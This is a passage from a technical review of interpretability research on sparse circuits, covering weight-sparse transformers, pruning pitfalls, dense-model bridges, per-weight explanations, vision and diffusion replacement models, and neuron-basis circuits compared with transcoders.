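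Channel 83 also tracks quote type outside the task. On ordinary code, the head writes positive values to it inside double-quoted strings, negative values inside single-quoted ones, and values near zero elsewhere. The researchers chose this node because it is unusually clean, and they say others are less so.

### A circuit that predicted the model's mistakes

The list-closing circuit gives better evidence, because it led to predictions about the full, unpruned model. One value channel in layer 2 detects open brackets, and its head averages that signal over the text so far. A head in layer 4 then promotes `]]` if the average exceeds a threshold.

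Averaging can give the wrong nesting depth when the context contains a stray bracket or the list is long. Suppose the detector has the value 1 on each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, the average is 0.1 for a flat list and 0.2 for a nested one, so the model predicts the right closing brackets for both. If a code comment before the flat list contains a stray open bracket, the average over 12 tokens is $2/12 \approx 0.17$, and the model should wrongly predict `]]`. If the nested list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly predict `]`.

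The real model made both mistakes. On long lists, its accuracy fell along with the activation of the channel that carries the average. Most of the circuits in Zhang and colleagues' IOI tests reproduced few of the model's errors, so a circuit that predicts new ones is impressive.

However, the drawing is simpler than the model. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out 59 other attention channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. They are more hopeful about string closing, where the four main components have 41 edges in total and the circuit uses nine of them.

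### Pruned circuits that the model does not use

Training a sparse model removes the reconstruction error, but pruning can create a new mismatch between the circuit and the model. Drori found several examples.

Pruning found a circuit with over 95% accuracy on a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the right continuation of "when leo went to the woods," is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task, so the nonsense task was harder, but the model had no reason to have learned the nonsense task at all. With so many nodes to choose from, the search can apparently assemble behaviour that the model doesn't have.

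Pruned circuits for real tasks can also misrepresent the full model. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to all tokens, and it works only because its remaining value channels are close to zero on other words. Some nodes also represent something different after pruning. For example, one node is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit.

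Drori then ran the pruning 100 times on sentences like "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", always with one male and one female name. A model can predict the right pronoun in these sentences by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. On sentences with two names of the same gender, where only the first rule works, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Many of the 77 runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that gave the right pronoun almost no probability on these same-gender sentences.

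Normalisation is part of the cause. Deleting nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the last normalisation step then scales up what remains, so a few weak contributions can determine the answer. Freezing the scale at its original values made circuits much larger, and improved behaviour on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

These results don't transfer directly to the OpenAI circuits. Drori set deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages did. Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues had also tried a stricter test, replacing deleted nodes with values drawn from other text, and found good circuits much harder to get. A small edge count at a fixed loss is not enough reason to trust a circuit, but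 the successful predictions about brackets are a reason to trust the bracket circuit.

### Capability against interpretability

When a model's total size is fixed, making its weights sparser gives smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues treated this as a trade-off between interpretability and capability, and traced it by varying the number of nonzero weights from 0.9 million to 14.8 million.

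Increasing a model's total size while keeping the same number of nonzero weights lowered the loss and made circuits smaller. Doubling the width, for example, leaves each neuron with about half as many connections and gives training more places to put them. Longer training also lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger.

The researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. For more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other jobs. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced a tool for browsing the released model. It has to show the strongest positive and negative activations separately because both have meanings. In their example, one unit is positive on the keyword "for" and negative on the function "sorted".

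The larger obstacle is that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense one of similar ability. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second when multiplying dense matrices but only about 60 trillion outside its matrix units, which are badly suited to scattered nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody is likely to train a frontier model this way.

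### Bridges to a dense model

Since dense models will stay in use, the researchers tried to make a sparse model explain one. They trained a sparse model together with a set of bridges, one before each attention and each MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which turns the dense model's residual stream $h^d_i$ into the sparse model's $h^s_i$, and a linear decoder $g_i$ for the way back. One part of the loss asks the translations to be accurate:

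$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\bigl(f_i(h^d_i),\,h^s_i\bigr) + \mathrm{NMSE}\bigl(g_i(h^s_i),\,h^d_i\bigr),$$

where NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. Two further terms test the models in combination. They start a text in one model, translate the residual stream at some point, finish in the other model, and penalise the KL divergence from the dense model's predictions.

A four-layer model has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to choose each from the dense or the sparse model. The loss covers only combinations that switch between the models once. A low loss on those combinations makes it more likely that corresponding layers perform similar computations, but doesn't guarantee it.

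To test a bridge, the researchers pick a channel in the sparse model's circuit and calculate how its activation would change on a contrasting prompt. They multiply this change by the direction the decoder assigns to the channel and add the result to the dense model's activations. Suppose a channel's activation is $+2$ for double quotes and $-2$ for single quotes, and its direction in the dense model is $(0.5, -0.25)$. A full-strength edit from double to single adds $-4 \times (0.5, -0.25) = (-2, 1)$, and a half-strength edit adds $(-1, 0.5)$.

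Gao and colleagues report two such edits, both in the same four-layer dense model. Changing the quote-type channel steeply raised the probability of a single quote at the end of a double-quoted string. The other edit changed a channel that is strongly negative on lines starting with "if", "while" or "except". This made the model more likely to put a colon after "return True", as if the line had been "while True", though the effect was less steep. The researchers call the results preliminary and consistent with at least partial success.

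Both edits test whether the two models represent the same information, but not whether they compute it in the same way. As Gao and colleagues note, a bridge is in effect an SAE whose features are the sparse model's channels. An SAE feature for quote type would probably allow the same edit even if the dense model computed the quote type in a completely different way. To test the circuit, one would have to change something early in the dense model and check that the effects pass through the steps the sparse circuit predicts.

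Other evidence on whether sparse and dense models work alike is mixed. Per-token losses correlated at 0.93 between a sparse and a dense model, and at 0.94 between two dense models with different random seeds, but two models can have high losses on the same tokens for different reasons. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and weight-sparse models to predict steps in short logical proofs. The dense and sparse models' circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The overlap in attention heads looked high, but it fell sharply when ties between equally ranked heads were broken at random instead of by a fixed rule. Sheng and Fu didn't use bridges, which might have made the circuits more similar.

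### Explaining one weight at a time

If individual weights have meanings, researchers could interpret a sparse model without first choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's website, Weightpedia, collects explanations of individual weights in the released OpenAI model, and their paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes how they automated the work.

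They set one weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short Python function $f$ that picks out such places. They then restore the weight only where $f$ is true, and separately only where it is false. If $\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the normal loss, $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ the loss with the weight restored where $f$ is true, then

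$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_f - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing - \mathrm{CE}_0}.$$

The "inverse" is recovery measured with the weight restored where $f$ is false instead of where it is true. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where $f$ is true leaves the loss 0.0001 above normal, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where $f$ is false leaves the loss 0.0008 above normal, the inverse is 0.2. An explanation passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25, and $f$ is true on no more than half of all tokens.

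The table gives the share of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed on new text and the share that still passed reliably across ten separate pieces of text.

| Model | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two Drori models are the best comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Changing the language model that writes the explanations shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points on the less strict test, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

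One weight in the OpenAI model matters only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that seems to detect digits has nine nonzero input weights with separate explanations, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, so "detects digits" is an incomplete description of it.

Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights lack a reliable explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that most parameters in these models have one, but they are counting the zeros. The functions also mostly depend on one token and its neighbours, so they can miss weights that depend on longer context. They describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes, and a circuit would need both.

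### Sparsity without the full cost

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) avoids pretraining by approximating a dense model's weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones, $W \approx AB$. Each unit between the two matrices reads from a few input coordinates through a column of $A$ and writes to a few output coordinates through a row of $B$. At equal loss, circuits of these units needed fewer edges than circuits of transcoder features, and fitting the units took less than 1% of the data. After some fine-tuning, the method also worked when all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small were replaced at once.

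Comparing methods by edge count again favours the one designed to make edges sparse. The units are also linear, so the MLP's nonlinearity remains between them. Readers may not be able to interpret single coordinates of a dense residual stream.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, keep the weights dense but limit how many neurons fire. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which at most 8 can fire per token. GPT-4o-mini used descriptions of the neurons to predict where they fire with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. For 14 of 15 prompts, at most 50 neurons recovered 95% of the probability of the model's prediction, and the median was 12. Each circuit covers only one prompt and leaves attention unexplained.

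Because this model's MLPs already have the form of a transcoder, Korznikov and colleagues could check whether a transcoder finds the right units. They gave the transcoder the true number of neurons and the true number active. Its reconstruction error was 1%, but its output directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the closest real ones. An SAE did worse, at 0.47.

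## Replacement models for image recognition and image generation

Circuit studies of language models mostly use short prompts, but an image model processes hundreds of tokens. A graph with a node for every feature at every token would be too large to read. Two projects have adapted sparse circuits to images, one for image recognition and one for image generation. Both sum each feature's effects over all image positions to keep the graphs readable.

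### Features linked across layers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Like a language model, it has attention layers, MLP layers and a residual stream. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies three of these models. ViT is a classifier trained on labeled photographs, CLIP learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2 learned from images without labels.

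For every layer, the researchers trained an SAE on the residual stream and used its features and its reconstruction error as nodes. Edges connect nodes in adjacent layers. They call the result a residual replacement model, although no attention or MLP layer gets a trained substitute. As in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, an edge is an estimate from gradients on one input:

$$I(u\to d) = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial m}{\partial d_j}\,\frac{\partial d_j}{\partial u_i}\,(u_i - u').$$

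Here $u_i$ is the earlier feature's activation at token $i$, $d_j$ is the later feature's activation at token $j$, and $u'$ is the earlier feature's median activation over the dataset. The metric $m$ is the logit of the target class minus the average logit of all classes. Suppose there is only one token, with $u = 3$ and $u' = 0$. If raising $u$ by 1 raises $d$ by 0.5, and raising $d$ by 1 raises $m$ by 0.2, the edge's weight is $3 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.3$.

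An image of 14 by 14 patches has more than 38,000 pairs of tokens. Since Kim and colleagues need only the total, they add up the terms for all the later tokens before computing the gradient, which makes the calculation about 200 times faster. They then build the circuit backwards from the last layer, where they keep the $k$ features with the largest effect on the class score. In each earlier layer, they keep the $k$ features with the largest effect through the features already chosen. This takes a few seconds per image.

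### 6,600 features and a curve detector

The researchers labeled 200 features in each layer, or about 6,600 across the three models. Early features tend to respond to colors and lines, and later ones to objects and their parts. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lines up with the patch grid. A feature five layers later responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found features more interpretable than neurons in every layer.

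The metric $m$ can also be the activation of a single feature, which gives a circuit for that feature instead of for a class. Kim and colleagues traced a ViT feature for the upper half of a curve this way. Color contrast features in the first layer feed a line detector in the second. Line detectors combine into a simpler curve detector in the third layer, which, together with other line detectors, activates the target feature in the fourth. Researchers had earlier found much the same sequence in InceptionV1, an image model without attention, so it is plausible in ViT too. However, the evidence for the ViT circuit consists of the graph and the images that activate each feature, and does not include interventions on the steps.

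Many strong edges in these circuits don't represent a new step of computation. In a circuit for recognizing a Granny Smith apple, Kim and colleagues compared the directions of features in neighboring layers. For most pairs of layers, the strongest edges connected features that pointed in nearly the same direction, so these edges mainly show the residual stream carrying information forward. One concept can therefore appear as a separate node in several layers, as with the Copenhagen features in single-layer transcoders.

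### What the gain of 1.6 times refers to

Kim and colleagues measured behavioural faithfulness on 1,500 ImageNet images, using the same formula as Marks and colleagues. They tested eleven circuit sizes, from no features to all of them, limited each score to between 0 and 1, and reported the area under the curve of score against circuit size. Their best circuits scored 94.1% for ViT, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP.

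These figures summarize results over many circuit sizes. The circuits drawn and interpreted in the paper have only three features per layer, about the smallest size tested, so they may be much less faithful.

The paper's claim of up to 1.6 times higher faithfulness compares two ways of computing gradients, not features with neurons. Ordinary gradients in vision transformers are noisy because attention and normalisation disturb them as they pass back through the network. The researchers adapted LibraGrad, which cuts or rescales some of these backward paths so that the contributions of the features and biases add up to the output. This raised faithfulness from 52.2% to 82.3% in CLIP, a factor of 1.6, and from 74.2% to 94.1% in ViT, a factor of 1.3.

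Kim and colleagues also tested the connections within a circuit by ablating its features in one layer and measuring how much the activations of its later features dropped. The score for ViT was 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for randomly chosen features. This is evidence of real connections, but it is much less impressive than the faithfulness score.

The researchers also used the circuits to edit ViT. Its circuit for "freight car" included a graffiti feature, because freight cars in the training photographs often have graffiti. They ablated one misleading feature for each of seven classes with this kind of problem. The model's score for telling real examples from images with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. Like the classifier edits by Marks and colleagues, this tests the features' labels but not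 the edges.

### What is lost by skipping attention

An edge in a residual replacement model combines everything that happens between two layers, so it doesn't show whether an attention head or the MLP carried the effect, or which patches the information came from and went to. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method captures attention and MLP layers only indirectly and doesn't explain what they do.

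Summing over tokens can also hide an effect completely. Suppose a wheel feature raises a car feature by 2 at its own patch and lowers it by a total of 2 across the neighboring patches, and each change matters equally to the class score. The edge then has a weight of zero, even though attention has an important effect. Summing also hides a central step in classification, in which an extra token in some vision transformers gathers information from the patches. Kim and colleagues leave the study of how this token interacts with the patches to future work.

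### Why repeated denoising is a harder test

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in several steps. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) used transcoders to trace circuits in FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion transformer that takes four steps. In the part of the model it studied, text and image tokens have separate residual streams and MLPs, and interact only through attention.

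The same MLP runs at every denoising step, but its inputs change a lot as the noise disappears, so one transcoder has to approximate it across a wide range of inputs. Mazur and colleagues therefore rescale and shift each transcoder's input by amounts that depend on the step. Removing this adjustment made little difference for image tokens. For text tokens, removing it roughly doubled the error in one tested layer, and in another the transcoder had 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features at a similar error.

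Errors build up across steps as well as layers, because each step starts from the output of the one before. A check on the local replacement model, which should differ from the original only by rounding, shows roughly how fast they grow. When the researchers used this model for the last step alone, the squared error in the final result was about 0.00008. When they used it for the first step alone, the error was about 0.025, roughly 300 times larger, because the three remaining steps of the original model amplified the differences.

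The circuits also change between steps, so a single graph can't explain how the model generates an image. Across 20 image features, text sources supplied 89.9% of the attribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last. The researchers confirmed this shift by suppressing text features for "cat", which removed the cat from 72.2% of images when done in the first two steps and from none when done in the last two.

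### Reconstruction and end-to-end results

Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks. Each has 49,152 features.

| | Image stream | Text stream |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance unexplained | 4–30% | 0.1–1.1% |
| Active features per token | 82–605 | 23–394 |

The text figures may overstate reconstruction quality because the model pads every prompt to 512 tokens, so most of the text data came from padding, which is probably easy to reconstruct. In three layers where the researchers also trained SAEs, transcoders did as well as the SAEs or slightly better with the same number of active features.

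They then generated images for 512 prompts with all 32 transcoders in place, without adding any errors back. The final latents, the compressed form of the image before decoding, had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 with the original model's and a squared error of 0.479. If the two sets of latents have about the same magnitude, this similarity implies a squared error of around 43% of the original's squared magnitude. The images kept the overall composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

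That is better than one might expect after four steps of accumulated errors. But "all MLPs replaced" refers only to the MLPs that have transcoders. The other 41 blocks ran unchanged and may have corrected some of the errors. The test also lacks a baseline, such as the similarity between images generated from the same noise with different prompts.

### Graphs that explain part of one feature

A DifFRACT graph explains the input to one feature at one position and one denoising step, with attention patterns frozen. For image features, the graph's feature nodes account for an average of only 46% of that input, and error nodes for 30%. For text features, feature nodes account for 84%. The error nodes include features that the search found but didn't trace further because it had reached its limit. Even after merging positions and pruning, the median graph for an image feature has 310 nodes and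 about 16,000 edges.

The graphs partly predict how ablating a feature in the original model affects other features. Mazur and colleagues ablated features one at a time and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. On 30 graphs, the rank correlation was 0.66 with a small search budget and 0.69 with a larger one, close to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found in a somewhat different test.

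The researchers also tested whether a graph helps to choose features that simpler methods would miss. FLUX.1 schnell often draws a red stop sign even when the prompt asks for a white one. The researchers suppressed an image feature for red, either alone or with three text features, on eight prompts of this kind with 30 images each. They chose the text features either from the graph or by how often each was active together with the red feature.

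| Features suppressed | Requested color | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red and three by co-activation | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage over co-activation in color was not statistically significant. Its main benefit was that fewer objects were destroyed, according to one human rater who didn't know which method produced each image. When a vision-language model rated the same images, the gap in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points and was no longer significant.

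The advantage was larger in two other models, FLUX.1 dev and SD3.5-medium, although only the vision-language model rated their images. On prompts where the models had drawn the usual color, features from the graph produced the requested color in 81.9% of FLUX.1 dev images, compared with 62.7% for co-activation, and in 65.7% of SD3.5-medium images, compared with 41.4%. SD3.5-medium had the least faithful graphs of the three models, and edits guided by those graphs destroyed the object in a third of its images.

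### Comparison with the models' own components

Kim and colleagues compared their feature circuits with circuits of neurons. The table gives the faithfulness of both kinds of circuit, with ordinary gradients and with the corrected ones.

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ordinary gradients | 26.3% | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
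| Features, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Feature circuits did better than neuron circuits in all three models, with a gap of 50 percentage points in CLIP. In ViT, though, correcting the gradients improved the neuron circuits, and switching from neurons to features then brought a further gain of about the same size. A poor search method can therefore make a model's own components look much worse than they are.

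The comparison shares two weaknesses with the one in *Sparse Feature Circuits*: its neurons are probably single entries of the residual stream, and its feature circuits can include error nodes. The scores also cover a range of circuit sizes, so they don't show how many neurons or features are needed to reach a given level of faithfulness.

Mazur and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs, and compared features chosen from the graph with other features from the same transcoders. Neither comparison shows whether circuits made of the diffusion model's own neurons or attention heads would be larger than the transcoder circuits, or less useful for guiding edits.

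## Sparse circuits traced without any replacement

In Marks and colleagues' tests on subject-verb agreement, circuits of SAE features were far smaller than circuits of neurons. Comparisons like this are a main reason for tracing circuits through learned features. But the gap could also come from a weak neuron baseline. Three projects from 2026 test that possibility by tracing circuits through a model's own neurons and attention heads, choosing more carefully which units to count and how to score them.

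### Neurons before the down-projection

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, first released in January, researchers at Stanford University and the AI research lab Transluce repeated the agreement benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B. Like most recent models, it uses a gated MLP:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\bigl(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\bigr),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\sigma$ is SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The neurons are the entries of the vector in the large brackets. The 2024 baseline instead counted entries of vectors such as the MLP's output, which comes after the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$.

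Each MLP neuron writes to many entries of its layer's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, and switching on one neuron changes nearly all of the output entries. A circuit made of output entries may therefore need thousands of nodes to carry what one neuron carries. There is also little reason to expect a single output entry to stand for a concept, because the model would compute the same thing if all the directions it writes to and reads from were rotated together.

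The researchers scored every node on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones, mean-ablated the rest and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. They measured behavioural faithfulness with the same formula as Marks and colleagues, and completeness by ablating the circuit itself and checking that the behaviour disappeared. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output entries, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

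### Scoring nodes with RelP

The second change was to replace integrated gradients with RelP (relevance patching). Integrated gradients requires computing ten gradients here, and its estimate can be noisy in deep models. RelP needs only one gradient, which it computes after making the network almost linear around the current input. To do this, it holds the attention weights, the normalisation denominators, and the sigmoid factor in $\mathrm{SiLU}(g) = g \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(g)$ at their current values, which leaves SiLU linear in $g$.

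A node's score is this gradient multiplied by the difference between the node's activations on the two sentences of a pair. The researchers call the linearised network a replacement model, but it has no trained parts and changes only the gradients. They tested every circuit in the original model.

Each neuron still multiplies its gate value by its up value, which would make RelP count effects twice. Suppose a neuron has a gate value of 2, an up value of 3 and a fixed sigmoid factor of 0.88. Its activation is $0.88 \times 2 \times 3 = 5.28$. Multiplying either the gate value or the up value by its gradient gives 5.28, so the two scores add up to twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product. Each score becomes 2.64, and the two add up to the activation.

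With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four agreement tasks. The model has almost 459,000 neurons at every token position. RelP helped SAE features much less. It slightly improved circuits of MLP-output features and did not improve circuits of residual-stream features. Part of the neurons' apparent disadvantage therefore came from the scoring method, as in Kim and colleagues' vision transformers.

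The comparison gave SAEs a small advantage, because their circuits could include error nodes. The result also held when the researchers scored nodes using single sentences instead of pairs. In Gemma 2 2B, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than MLP output circuits, and in Gemma 2 9B they were also much smaller. Neurons came close to SAE features in both models. The evidence supports rough equality on this benchmark, which tests subject-verb agreement, a simple task.

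RelP's advantage over other scoring methods may be narrower than these results suggest. The researchers also tested it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2025. One of the benchmark's scores averages $|1 - \text{faithfulness}|$ over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. Over five tasks in Llama 3.1, RelP and a simpler method that uses one ordinary gradient both averaged 0.08, and the best version of integrated gradients averaged 0.10. This test scored whole attention heads and MLP layers, so it doesn't compare neurons with SAE features.

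### Few nodes but many edges

A circuit with few nodes can still be hard to read if it has many edges. To test edges, the researchers started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which can form about half a million pairs, and kept only the strongest connections. RelP worked best when it measured only direct effects, which don't pass through other MLP layers. Even then, the circuit needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, whereas Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit in a weight-sparse model has nine edges.

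A smaller example is more encouraging. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and kept the 257 neurons with high scores. Using automatically written descriptions, they chose 23 neurons with clear meanings and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match the ones Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a CLT.

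The researchers then rescaled each group's activations in the original model. Rescaling could change the most likely answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model produce the capitals of other states. Rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. These results are direct evidence about the original model, unaffected by reconstruction error. But the readable circuit leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

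### Turning an MLP into its own sparse substitute

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, released in October 2026 by researchers from Anthropic and its fellows programme, makes a more direct comparison. It examines whether a model's original neurons can serve the same purpose as a transcoder when only a few are allowed to be active per token.

They first split each neuron in two. Let $g$ and $u$ be a neuron's gate and up values. When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g) \approx g$, so the activation is roughly $g\,u$ and its gradient is

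$$u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}},$$

where $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$ are the neuron's rows in the two input matrices. Strong activations mostly have a positive $g$, while $u$ can have either sign. If $g$ and $u$ are both 3, the gradient points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$. If $u$ is $-3$ instead, it points along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$. These two directions are nearly at right angles, so the researchers treat positive and negative activations as separate units that write in opposite directions.

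For each token, they keep the $k$ strongest units in a layer and set the rest to zero. They usually set $k$ to 32, 64 or 128. In Gemma 3 4B, 64 is about 0.6% of a layer's 10,240 neurons.

Dropping so many neurons distorts the output, so the researchers also trained corrections. If $y$ is the pruned output and $x$ the layer's input, two of the variants are

$$\hat y_{\text{recon}} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b, \qquad \hat y_{\text{recon+skip}} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b.$$

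The first correction adjusts the directions in which the surviving neurons write. The second adds a path that bypasses the neurons. A third variant also gives every unit an extra vector to write when it is active. With any of these corrections, the method includes trained parts, although the units are still the model's own neurons.

### Reconstruction against replacement

The researchers use FVU to judge reconstruction. They use KL divergence and top-1 agreement to judge replacement, meaning how well the whole model works with the substitutes in place.

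A substitute with a lower squared error does not always preserve the model's predictions better. Suppose an MLP outputs $(10, 1)$ and later layers read only the second number. A substitute that outputs $(10, 0)$ has a squared error of 1 but loses everything the later layers use. One that outputs $(7, 1)$ has a squared error of 9 but leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

Pruned neurons behaved more like the second substitute once they had a correction. On Gemma 3 4B, they had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a substantially higher FVU. Adding the skip path and the extra vectors improved FVU but not KL divergence. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. They found the same pattern in other models.

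The advantage depends on the correction, though. In the main text, the researchers report that uncorrected neurons on Gemma 3 4B have a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. Only the corrected neurons clearly beat transcoders there. But the researchers also write in an appendix that transcoders have substantially higher KL divergence than every neuron variant, which would include uncorrected neurons.

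The corrections also seem to favour neurons, because the researchers trained them partly on KL divergence, the measure on which neurons then scored better. Transcoders might also improve with a similar correction and the same extra training.

Neurons did not score better than transcoders overall on attribution graphs. Over 30 prompts, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons at 10 to 100 active units per token, though transcoders of another type did not. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on an output is explained in one prompt's graph, while KL divergence measures how much the model's predictions change when the transcoder replaces the MLP. A transcoder can therefore have a higher replacement score than neurons and still change the predictions more.

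### Transcoder features that copy neurons

The paper's subtitle calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise". To find them, the researchers compare the direction a feature reads with the directions each neuron reads, and the direction the feature writes with the one the neuron writes. If both cosine similarities to the same neuron exceed a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7, they call the feature a neuron feature. Matches this close are very unlikely to occur by chance, because the cosine similarity of two random directions in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B typically has a magnitude of about 0.02.

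The share of neuron features depends on whether one counts all features or only those active on a given token. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features make up 8.9% of one transcoder's features but 63.8% of its activations. In the 27B model, the figures are 37.1% and 82.8%. These figures use the 0.6 threshold. At 0.7, neuron features make up 14% to 59% of the active features in the second half of the 13 transcoders tested.

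The share of nodes in attribution graphs is more relevant for circuits. The table gives this share for graphs pruned to 25 features per token, again with a threshold of 0.6.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 29% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 30% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% | 54% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 63% | 53% |

Much of the late part of these graphs, but not the early part, could therefore use the model's own neurons with little change. This fits the idea that early layers rely more on superposition.

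A neuron feature is an inexact copy of its neuron. The neuron's activation is a very good predictor of when the feature fires, but in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired only about a third as often as its neuron. The transcoder seems to keep the neuron's strong activations and drop the weaker ones.

The researchers also argue that neuron features are the part of a transcoder most likely to reflect the original MLP. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they calculated how the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder respond to tiny changes in their input, and found that the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave the same similarity, while all other features together gave about 0.05. However, a transcoder can respond wrongly to tiny changes and still respond correctly to larger ones, such as replacing a word.

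Their evidence from repeated training is more mixed. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed. In one pair, with 256,000 features per transcoder, about 20,400 features appeared in both runs, and 12,600 of these were neuron features. But when they used JumpReLU, the activation function in Anthropic's CLTs, about 67,000 features appeared in both runs. The transcoder had only about 13,000 neuron features in total, so at least four-fifths of the recurring features were not neuron features. The researchers don't explain these other features, which weaken the claim that only neuron features correspond to something stable in the model.

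An arithmetic example also suggests that features other than neuron features matter more than the researchers suppose. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and removing them lowers accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Removing 87 related transcoder features lowers it to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely match the neurons lowers it to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 as well therefore apparently lowers accuracy by another 45 percentage points, so they seem to act as backups. The researchers dismiss these 24 as artefacts because removing them alone has no noticeable effect.

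### Do neurons still mix meanings?

Defenders of learned features can accept all these sparsity results. A circuit of 200 neurons is no easier to understand than one of 200 features if each neuron has several meanings, and both papers contain evidence that many neurons do.

One neuron in the agreement circuits, in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, has a negative activation on plural subjects in English. Its activation is positive, though less consistently, on Spanish and Portuguese words for being able to do something. Splitting neurons by sign separates these two meanings, but it can't separate meanings that share a sign.

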